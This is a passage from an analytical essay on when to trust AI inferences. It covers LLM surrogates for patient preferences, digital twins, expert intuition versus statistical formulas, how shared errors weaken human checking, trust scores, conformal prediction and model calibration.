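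The closest thing to a test so far is a small study by Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, in which 15 people in Singapore trained a program built on GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them. Each person considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in dispute. The program's decisions matched its user's in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 percent).

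These people had just told the program their preferences, so the result is little evidence of what it could infer from a patient's old emails. The scenarios also differed a good deal in severity, so a stranger might also have scored well by answering "yes" to resuscitation in the two hopeful ones and "no" in the three bleak ones.

Another experiment suggests that language models can fail to use personal information they are given. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney and asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82 percent of the others correctly when people had to choose, so the examples evidently contained enough information about the person.

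### How consistent is the person?

No predictor can do very well if the person herself is inconsistent. In *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences* (Vélez, Leong and colleagues, 2016), people saw a stranger's choices among 16 invented films and predicted the stranger's choices among 16 others. They were right 57 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A statistical model given the same choices was right 59 percent of the time, which was not significantly better. In an earlier experiment, the "stranger" was a program that always chose by the same preferences, and the films came with keywords describing them. People predicted 77 percent of the program's choices correctly.

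Because of this limit, researchers often divide a predictor's accuracy by the person's own consistency. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for language models that stood in for 1,052 American adults. In the revised version of their study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and then answered surveys, including the core questions of the General Social Survey, which is widely used to study Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The researchers gave a language model information about a participant, but not her answer to a particular question, and asked it to answer that question as she would. Two weeks after the first surveys, the participants answered the questions again and gave the same answers 79.5 percent of the time.

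The last two columns below are calculated from the study's figures:

| Prediction from | Percent right | As a percentage of people's own consistency | Percentage of the way from the majority answer to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3 | 75 | 0 |
| Demographic details | 60.4 | 76 | 5 |
| The interview | 69.4 | 87 | 50 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 92 | 67 |

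Giving the same answer for all 1,052 people, without knowing anything about any of them, would score 75 percent on the scale in the third column, so every method looks good there. The last column measures each method against that baseline, and shows that demographic details added almost nothing while the interview added a good deal.

People easily mistake the scaled figure for plain accuracy. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues write that the model in an interview study was about 85 percent accurate, approaching people's own consistency. They appear to mean the first version of Park and colleagues' study. In that version, the 85 percent was the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency, so the share of correct answers was lower.

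A person's consistency also isn't a true upper limit on how accurately others can predict her answers. Suppose she gives one answer 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time. The probability that her answers on two occasions match is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. A friend who always predicts her usual answer will be right 80 percent of the time, which is 118 percent of her consistency.

Despite these problems with the scale, the study gives good evidence that a model can use what a person has said about herself. The researchers compared each participant's simulation with a generic one that had no information about anyone. With only demographic details, the participant's simulation matched the generic one 75 percent of the time and the real person 61 percent. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the generic one 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent.

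### Accuracy and correlation

Companies and researchers call such simulations digital twins. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested them on new questions and got much poorer results. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods. They compared the people's answers with their twins' on 164 measures.

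The team scored accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people for each question, which shows whether the people who gave higher answers had twins who did so too:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
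|---|---|---|
| None (answers chosen at random) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629 and the model does nearly as well with no information about the person. Peng and colleagues compare the correlation of about 0.20 to the one between height and intelligence.

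Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because most people's answers are fairly close together. A predictor that gives everyone a typical answer will rarely be far off, even though it doesn't distinguish between people. The twins partly did this, as their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 measures.

Correlation can also improve without much change in accuracy. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographic details who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only the demographic details might predict 3 for both, but with more information it might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is wrong by one point, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order. Doctors would need more than the right order, because a predictor could rank patients perfectly by how much they want treatment, yet overestimate every one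 of them and so recommend treatment for some who would refuse it.

It also matters how researchers calculate the correlation. Suppose two patients rate how much they would want three treatments, and a predictor gives both of them the average rating for each treatment:

| Treatment | First patient | Second patient | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Dialysis | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
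| Ventilator | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each patient's three ratings have a correlation of 1 with the predictions, even though the predictions don't distinguish between patients on any one treatment. The first version of Park and colleagues' study reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues found, and Peng's team points out that that version calculated the correlation for each person across questions.

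This doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. In the revised version, simulations that used the interview and survey answers did reflect what was particular to each person. That version used a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which may be part of the reason. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, but they also tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and got modest results at best with all of them.

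Accuracy probably depends on the questions too. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. They estimate that participants had still stated the answer to about one in ten of the questions scored, and had given some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues' new studies asked about things that may have had little to do with participants' earlier answers.

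The same study by Park and colleagues shows that interviewing someone at length may not help predict their choices when the link is weaker. Participants also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for instance, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given survey answers and a two-hour interview about the person's life were off by 0.29 on average. Simulations given only demographic details were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. A decision about a ventilator may be closer to these games than to a survey question, because few patients have made one before.

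## Whether resemblance to human inference is a reason for trust

We sometimes accept people's judgements for reasons other than accuracy. Doctors let relatives decide for an unconscious patient even though relatives are wrong about the patient's wishes nearly a third of the time, and many people think a daughter is entitled to speak for her mother in a way that a stranger with a more accurate formula is not. At work, though, we mostly accept a colleague's judgement because we expect it to be right, and the argument from similar cases concerns this kind of acceptance. Before we can decide whether to accept a system's inferences because it infers as we do, we need to know what makes a person's judgement from similar cases worth accepting.

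### When a person's recognition is reliable

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists with opposite views of intuition, worked out an influential answer together. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong, and Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition was very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they expected to disagree and mostly didn't. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back information the expert has stored in memory, and that information provides the answer.

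Klein's fire commanders worked in roughly this way. They usually considered only one course of action, suggested by their experience of earlier fires, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and found a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

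A trader with a strong feeling about a share may also be going by what he recognises, but Kahneman and Klein see much less reason to trust him. They set two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment has to be regular, so that things a person can notice reliably predict what happens next. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, whereas any public information that predicted a share's future price would already have affected its current price. Second, the person needs a chance to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that expertise requires a predictable task and immediate, accurate feedback.

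Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of them did fall ill because he had spread the infection, so his record would have looked excellent.

The secretary from the scheduling example has a milder version of this problem. His employer complains when he accepts a meeting she didn't want, but she may never hear about a meeting he declined that she would have enjoyed. He therefore learns from only one kind of mistake and may become too ready to decline. The scheduling program would have the same problem if it answered invitations by itself and stored its own refusals as further evidence of what she wants. A daughter deciding about a ventilator is in a worse position,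 because she may face the decision only once and her mother may never be able to tell her whether she got it right.

Even a good record covers only the tasks on which someone earned it. Auditors may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is typical of professionals. People also can't reliably tell us which of their judgements are good. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could predict how each would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

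The nurse and the trader can both be using recognition, so recognition can't be what makes the nurse trustworthy. She is trustworthy because what she judges gives reliable signs and she has had many chances to learn them. An operator who is told that a learned system infers as people do still doesn't know whether it is more like the nurse or the trader.

Resemblance might be a less direct reason for trust. Kahneman and Klein believe that people normally find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and quick feedback. If we knew that a system learned as people do, we could infer from a regular environment and good feedback that it had probably learned the right cues too. But networks often learn cues that a person would ignore. A network that recognises cows partly by the green field behind them may have been trained on millions of accurately labelled examples, and cows have features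 that reliably identify them, but it could still fail on a cow standing on a beach. A regular environment and good feedback are therefore not enough reason to trust a learned system, and someone has to test it on cases where the wrong cue and the right one would lead to different answers.

### Formulas that do not think like experts

Statistical formulas, by contrast, can predict well without much resembling expert judgement. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared simple formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

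A much larger review by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and neither in the other 65. The formulas' clearest successes included predicting college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts. This is strong evidence against preferring expert judgement by default on such tasks, but it doesn't show that formulas usually do better, since they did so in just under half the studies.

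A 1970 study by Goldberg helps explain why experts are often less accurate than simple formulas. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician by estimating how much weight she gave to each of the test's eleven scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

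A formula that captures a clinician's policy can be more accurate than she is because it applies the policy every time, while people are inconsistent. Suppose the formula has a correlation of 0.4 with the truth, and her actual judgements have a correlation of 0.8 with the formula because her mood and attention vary. If these variations are unrelated to the patient's condition, her judgements have a correlation of only 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, with the truth.

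For the argument from resemblance, this is an awkward result. Goldberg's formulas were useful partly because they resembled the clinicians, whose knowledge they had captured. But they were better than the clinicians because of a difference. If we had made them more lifelike by adding the clinicians' inconsistency, they would have become less accurate. (Consistency doesn't remove a mistake in the policy itself. A clinician who gives too much weight to one scale passes that error on to her formula, which then makes it every time.)

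Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding that experts are inept from studies that compare them with formulas. Those studies mostly concern noisy or very complex situations, where even the best available cues are weak, and the formulas were often wrong too. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly outperform people in two situations. One is when cues are so weak that people have trouble finding them and using them consistently. The other is when the task is so predictable that people's main mistakes come from lapses of attention, as with automatic trains at airports.

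They also list several requirements for a formula: its designers must have good reason to think they have included the right variables, they must be able to measure the outcome reliably, they need a body of similar cases, and conditions must stay stable enough for the formula to remain valid. All of these concern the task and the data, and none requires the formula to work as an expert does.

If a system has a good record on a task, its resemblance to a person adds little reason to accept its answers. Resemblance matters more when there is no such record, because people then need another basis for deciding. But it is also weakest as evidence in that case, because a trader with unreliable intuitions can reach judgments in the same way as a nurse with reliable ones.

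### Whether asking more of machines is a double standard

If a good track record under suitable conditions is enough for trusting people's judgment, it may seem unfair to also require explanations from machines. Young noted in 2022 that some US states require companies that use algorithms in hiring to explain the steps of the process, although human recruiters don't have to explain every decision.

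A loan officer can give a reason for turning someone down, but that reason may not be what caused her decision, because people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, the paper behind the double-standard argument, quotes a researcher who thinks that much depends on the first few seconds and that a well-dressed applicant therefore has a better chance than an unshaven one.

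We still usually find short reasons adequate. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, we accept that reason without a description of her brain. Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain behaviour in terms of physics, design, or beliefs and desires. We accept the third kind of explanation from people, and Zerilli and colleagues think we should prefer something similar from machines, such as an account of which facts counted most in a decision.

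They support a right to explanation and object only to demands for a system's inner workings, especially when meeting those demands would mean using a less accurate system. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in certain safety-critical fields, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". The committee did not propose accepting less accuracy from doctors or judges in exchange for more transparency.

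Hill replies that people and AI systems are opaque in different ways. We don't know in detail how the brain makes someone duck when a bat comes towards her eyes, but we know that people duck. On his view, the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable and much the same from person to person, because they evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and have different goals, so we have a better idea of what hidden processes might lead to in a person than in an AI system.

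Hill's most extreme example is the fear that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips by carrying out its instructions in a strange way. A more ordinary worry is discrimination. People are racist in ways we have learned to expect, but an opaque system might discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Hill applies the same standard to humans, adding that if there were new kinds of humans who varied and changed as much as AI systems do, we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them either.

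This is a good answer to the charge of a double standard, but it overstates how uniform people are. Goldberg's clinicians were not even consistent with themselves. Familiar reasoning can also be unsafe, because people can share a prejudice for centuries.

Hill's reply also gives a better reason to care about resemblance than the original argument does. He distrusts AI systems partly because we can't foresee their errors, so evidence that a particular system errs as people do should reduce his distrust. But that evidence has to come from the kind of task the system will do, because models in the 2026 comparisons shared people's mistakes on everyday questions but made the opposite mistakes on riddles.

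Another reason to ask for more from machines is that we can often get it. In the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people, a control system pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty sensor gave a wrong reading of its angle. We could say that the system "believed" the nose was too high, but an engineer trying to prevent another crash needs to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. We can't inspect or alter a colleague's brain in this way, so it is consistent to examine a machine's design but not a person's. The example mainly shows what investigators need, however. Someone refused a loan may learn more from a short reason than from a description of the network.

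### Questions and consequences

People can also answer questions about their decisions. Suppose the secretary declines the Friday budget review and his employer asks why. He says that she teaches on Fridays, and she tells him that the class has ended. His reason was useful whether or not it was what moved him, because she could check it against the facts and see that the decision was wrong. Zerilli and colleagues' point about invented reasons doesn't weaken this reason for wanting explanations.

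The ability to give checkable reasons doesn't separate people from all machines, however. A language model can also give a reason that its user can check, while the early scheduling program gave a confidence figure that contained no information about Friday classes. A plausible reason can also do harm if the user doesn't check it. An operator who values the secretary's answers to questions should therefore ask whether a particular system gives checkable reasons, and whether anyone has time to check them.

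Responsibility is harder to reproduce. The secretary may lose his job if he keeps making mistakes, which may be part of why he asks when he is unsure. Kahneman and Klein observe that people in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to recognise the limits of their expertise. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, typically resist requests for judgements outside their field. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, perhaps partly because it put them at personal risk.

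That last suggestion is tentative, but it weakens the claim that equal records deserve equal acceptance. The secretary's record partly reflects his fear of being wrong. A program has no job to lose, so it will hold back in doubtful cases only if its designer or operator makes it do so. Kozierok and Maes did this by letting the user set a threshold below which the program would not answer for her. If the program still sends a bad refusal, she can't pass the blame to it and will have to apologise to the colleague herself.

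### The same mistake in every copy

A secretary's mistake usually affects one office, but a company can install the same program in thousands. Suppose 1,000 secretaries in different offices each face the same unusual invitation, and each has a 10 percent chance of answering it wrongly. If their errors are independent, about 100 of them will get it wrong, usually between 80 and 120. If 1,000 identical copies of a program face it instead, and the program mishandles 10 percent of such invitations, there is a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 copies will get it wrong, and otherwise none will.

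The expected number of mistakes is 100 in both cases, so a record of average accuracy would not show the difference. But the risk of everyone making the same mistake at once is more serious. If 100 people miss a company meeting, the others can tell them what happened, but if all 1,000 miss it, the meeting can't take place. The aircraft system carried this more serious risk because every other aircraft with that design had the same weakness.

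Having many copies also makes a mistake easier to correct. Once someone finds it, a single correction can remove it from every copy, while 1,000 secretaries would each need to learn the lesson. Zerilli and colleagues compare compulsory software upgrades to continuing education for professionals, and upgrades seem to work better in this respect. A mistake is therefore most dangerous when many copies make it at once and people are slow to notice.

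The contrast is weaker in practice than in the example. Copies of a scheduling program that learn from different users will behave differently, and secretaries who took the same course or follow the same company policy may all make the same error. So an operator should ask how similar the judges' errors are, whether the judges are people or programs.

### What shared errors do to checking

People usually deal with an unreliable system by having someone check its answers. Suppose the system and the checker would each be wrong on 10 percent of cases, and the checker catches the system's error whenever she would have got the case right herself. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1), and the system's errors on those cases go uncaught. If they make exactly the same errors, she catches none of them, and 10 percent of the answers are still wrong after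 she has checked them.

Most pairs will fall somewhere between. Geirhos and colleagues' measure of error consistency, κ, is 0 when errors overlap only by chance and 1 when they coincide. If the system and checker have the same error rate p, the share of wrong answers that go uncaught is

p² + κ·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this gives:

| Error consistency (κ) | Wrong answers left uncaught, percent of all cases |
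|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 |

A fairly modest overlap, as in the second row, lets through more than three times as many errors as no overlap. Some overlap is likely even between very different judges, because a blurred photograph or an ambiguous invitation is hard for everyone.

The calculation also assumes that the checker examines every answer. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. If the checker approves 30 percent of the answers without looking, and her errors are otherwise independent of the system's, the share of answers with uncaught errors rises from 1 percent to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1, or 3.7 percent.

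Resemblance therefore has a drawback that is missing from the argument from similar cases. A system that errs as people do is the hardest kind for a person to correct by judging whether its answers seem right, because someone who is easily misled by a familiar-looking case will find the system's mistake sensible.

Yet resemblance to human inference also makes a system's errors easier to foresee. People often go wrong on questions about compass directions after someone turns round. Suppose a system makes the same mistakes and is wrong on 10 percent of all cases, and that such questions make up a fifth of the cases but contain 80 percent of the errors. An operator who knows about the human mistakes can have someone work through that fifth with a map, leaving only 2 percent of all cases wrong without anyone checking the rest.

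Someone who knows that people confuse directions can still confuse them in a particular case, so she needs a map, and a second person who relies on the same intuition may add very little. Resemblance to human inference therefore helps people decide where to check a system, but it hinders a checker who uses the same method as the system. The most useful check on a humanlike system may be one that works quite differently from it, such as a calculator, a written rule or a phone call to the person concerned.

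Developers face the same trade-off when they train systems to be more like people. The Google DeepMind networks retrained to judge similarity as people do should surprise their users less often. They may also be less useful as a second opinion, because they now share more of their users' view of which things are alike.

### Judging a model from a few answers

Errors are harder to foresee when a system can do many different things. Users can't test a language model on every question they might ask, so they try a few and guess how it will do on the rest, as they would with a new colleague. If a colleague can answer questions about college physics, they will probably trust him with simple arithmetic.

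Psychologists commonly use "generalize" to mean forming abstractions and learning concepts, while machine-learning researchers often mean that a system stays accurate on data unlike its training data. If a developer truthfully reports that a model generalizes well in the machine-learning sense, a user may still suppose that it has grasped the concept and will apply it wherever a person would.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what follows from such guesses. An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions, but in practice people give a model the questions they think it can answer. The model's deployed performance is therefore

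Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x|f) is the share of the questions given to that model that are question x. A model can do badly on this measure because it knows little, or because people misjudge what it knows.

Their example has two models that can both do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but neither can do single-variable calculus. The user works out correctly that the first model can only do arithmetic. She sees the second succeed at harder mathematics and concludes that it can do all three. If she has equal numbers of each kind of question, the results are:

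| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, multivariable calculus |
| Questions she gives it | Arithmetic | All three kinds |
| Deployed performance | 100 percent | 67 percent |

The second model can answer everything the first can and more, but it performs worse when deployed. The user's guess would have been sensible about a person, since people normally learn single-variable calculus first. The guess is wrong here because the model's abilities don't go together the way a person's do. That kind of resemblance matters a good deal to a user, and comparing overall accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

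Whether the user is worse off with the second model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives her 100 right answers, and the second gives her 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, she is still better off with the second model.

Vafa and colleagues also proved that if one model can answer every question another can, and each gets some questions right and some wrong, then the weaker model performs better under some pattern of use. The result is modest, because the pattern might consist of giving the stronger model only questions it can't answer. To find out whether the problem is likely to arise, they needed to know how people generalize in practice.

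The researchers collected 18,972 examples of people's judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks for language models. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers didn't name any particular model.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers began selecting pairs that seemed more likely to change them. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do so. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a method that knew only whether the model's earlier answer was right. So people's generalizations follow patterns that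 depend on what the questions are about.

BERT's predictions also suggest that mistakes influence people more than successes do. On random pairs, the average predicted chance that someone would change their estimate was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. For example, seeing a model miss an easy question about colours lowers people's confidence that it can do difficult chemistry, while seeing it answer correctly raises their confidence only a little.

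These patterns sometimes misled people. Llama-2 70B, a language model by Meta, correctly tracked three people who swapped positions in a football match but failed a question with almost the same wording. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a simple arithmetic question wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

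To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. For a single question, the score is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's confidence that it will be right, and α is how much a mistake matters compared with a right answer. Someone who cares only about these gains and losses should use the model when b is at least α/(1 + α). If α is 1, she needs to be 50 percent confident, and if α is 99, she needs to be 99 percent confident. The team averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the eight models:

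| Model | α = 1 | α = 9 | α = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when a mistake counted as much as a right answer or nine times as much, but worst when a mistake counted 99 times as much. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, leading people to use them for questions the models can't answer.

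The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The highest and lowest scores in the last column differ by only 0.013 in a sample of 500 pairs of questions. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. For both Alpaca and GPT-4, people's confidence on those questions averaged a little over 60 percent, so the difference between the models was tiny.

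The study used BERT to estimate people's confidence and did not observe anyone deciding whether to use a model. Its score counts 60 percent confidence as 60 percent of a decision to use the model, but a careful user who needed 99 percent confidence would not use it at all. The survey also showed people only one earlier answer, whereas regular users see hundreds and may learn where a model tends to fail. All eight models are now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

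The examples of failed guesses are more persuasive than the ranking, and the arithmetic-and-calculus example shows why they matter. It also shows that a model can become easier to use well without becoming more like a person. If the second model declined questions about single-variable calculus, its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise from 67 to 100 percent, although its mathematical abilities would be no greater and just as unlike a person's.

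## When an operator should accept, check or refuse an inference

A system that declines the questions it would get wrong is easier to use well, but somebody has to decide when it should decline. Suppose a neural network handles the user's invitations, and it infers that she would turn down the Friday budget review. As the operator, she can let it send the refusal, make it ask her first, or have it leave the invitation alone. To choose, she needs to know whether it learned from invitations like this one, how often it is right when it is this confident, and how much harm a wrong refusal would do. She also has to decide whether she wants a program to do this for her at all.

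### Has the system seen cases like this one?

Coverage is how well past cases represent the current one. An operator can estimate it by looking up the most similar past cases, even if the system itself doesn't work that way.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a simple check of this sort, which they called the trust score:

trust score = distance to the nearest other category / distance to the predicted category

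Suppose a new invitation is at a distance of 1 from the nearest one the user declined and 3 from the nearest one she accepted. If the network predicts "decline", the score is 3. If it predicts "accept", the score is 1/3, a sign that the prediction doesn't match the closest examples. Before measuring distances, the method discards the most isolated cases in each category, so one invitation she declined by mistake is less likely to make a prediction look well supported.

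The trust score picked out correct predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did when cases had a small or moderate number of features, but it worked less well when they had very many. Jiang and colleagues also proved, under some assumptions, that when the score is high, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. A high score doesn't mean that the prediction is probably right, because even the best possible classifier is often wrong on some cases.

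Because the score is a ratio, it can also hide poor coverage. Distances of 1 and 3 give a score of 3, and so do distances of 20 and 60, although in the second case the program has no example close to the new invitation. The user should look at the distances as well.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, looked for neighbours inside the network. Each layer turns a case into a new list of numbers, so two invitations can be far apart in one layer and close together in another. Their method finds the nearest training cases at every layer and, for each possible answer, counts how many have a different label. It then works out what share of past cases held out of training had at least as many disagreeing neighbours. The largest such share for any answer is the prediction's credibility.

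Suppose the network has three layers and the method finds five neighbours at each, making fifteen in all:

| Invitation | Neighbours against "decline" | Neighbours against "accept" | Share for "decline" | Share for "accept" | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday budget review | 2 | 13 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Something unusual | 7 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The first prediction looks ordinary, since 40 percent of the past cases had at least as many neighbours whose answer differed from the right one. Neither answer has much support for the second, unusual invitation. Papernot and McDaniel also define confidence as 1 minus the second-largest share, which is 0.98 for this invitation. It is high only because the rival answer also fits poorly, so credibility is the better guide to coverage.

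Later methods combined these sources of evidence. For example, *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) used a case's neighbours together with the classifier's own output. But a network may still not have learned the features that would show a case to be new, which is a more basic problem.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. They tested a standard method that flags a picture if its features are far from those of the training pictures. Given a random dog picture and a random familiar picture, the method rated the dog as more unusual with probability 0.537, barely better than a coin toss. The network placed dogs among the cats because it could tell cats from trucks and airplanes without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

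Choosing better features helps only if we know what kind of new case to expect. When Li and colleagues kept only the features most useful for detecting a particular set of new pictures, detection improved by more than ten percentage points on average. In one test, the features that worked best for one set made detection worse on others.

Other methods flag a case when the network is unsure how to label it, but being unsure about a case is also not the same as the case being new. A network trained only on cats and dogs may be unsure about a blurred cat, even after seeing thousands of cats, and may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and training on examples of unusual cases don't remove the problem.

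The scheduling program has the same weakness. If it has no record of the user's Friday class, all the nearest neighbours will still indicate that she would decline after the class ends in June, and the program will pass the coverage check. With a language model, she usually can't look up the training cases, but she can compare a new request with those she has already tested the model on.

### How often is it right when it is this confident?

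Suppose the program reports 90 percent confidence that she would decline. Its confidence is well calibrated if it is right on about 90 of every 100 invitations for which it reports that figure. Calibration alone doesn't make the figure useful. A program that is right 70 percent of the time and reports 70 percent confidence for every invitation is perfectly calibrated, but she can't use its confidence to decide which invitations to check.

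Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold from past errors without assuming that the program's confidence is calibrated. It needs a set of past cases with known answers that nobody used in training, called calibration cases. For each one, compute a score that is higher when the program did worse on it, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. If the user accepts an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

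⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a new case, the program keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 past invitations and an error rate of 10 percent, the position is 20 × 0.9, or 18. If the eighteenth score is 0.60, the program keeps every answer it gives a probability of at least 0.40. If it gives "decline" 0.85 and "accept" 0.15 for the budget review, it keeps only "decline" and can send the refusal. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, it keeps both and should ask.

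The rule works because, if the new invitation comes from the same mixture as the 19 old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the scores are ranked together. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the program keeps the right answer. Guaranteeing an error rate of 10 percent requires at least 9 past cases, and guaranteeing 1 percent requires at least 99.

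If the class has ended since the user collected her calibration cases, the symmetry no longer holds, so the guarantee doesn't either. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all invitations. If one invitation in ten is unusual, a program that keeps the right answer on 95 percent of ordinary invitations but only 45 percent of unusual ones still averages 90 percent.

The guaranteed error rate covers all invitations, but an operator can also easily mistake it for the error rate on those the program answers alone. Suppose the program keeps both answers for 50 of 100 invitations and a single answer for the other 50. It can't lose the right answer when it keeps both, so if it loses the right answer 10 times in 100, all 10 errors fall among the 50 invitations it answers alone. Its error rate on those would be 20 percent, although the stated rate is 10 percent. The user should therefore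 also count the program's errors on the past invitations that it would have answered without asking her.

The confidence a language model reports may have little to do with how often the model is right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model picks up from text the way people talk when they feel sure or unsure, but doesn't learn how accurate such talk tends to be. It grants that developers can add calibration from outside, for instance by conformal prediction, but argues that models working directly on quantitative records could have it built in.

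Recent tests give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured models' stated confidence on multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, which squares the gap between confidence and outcome. A right answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so lower averages are better. Two models did better than the human tester, though one person is a weak standard for people in general. Scores usually improved with larger models and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident.

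Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found the opposite error on much harder questions. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, but more often than not it had given higher chances to the problems it settled than to those it didn't. Choosing the problems this way probably added to the overconfidence, because anyone who picks only the problems that look easiest will pick many whose difficulty they have underestimated.

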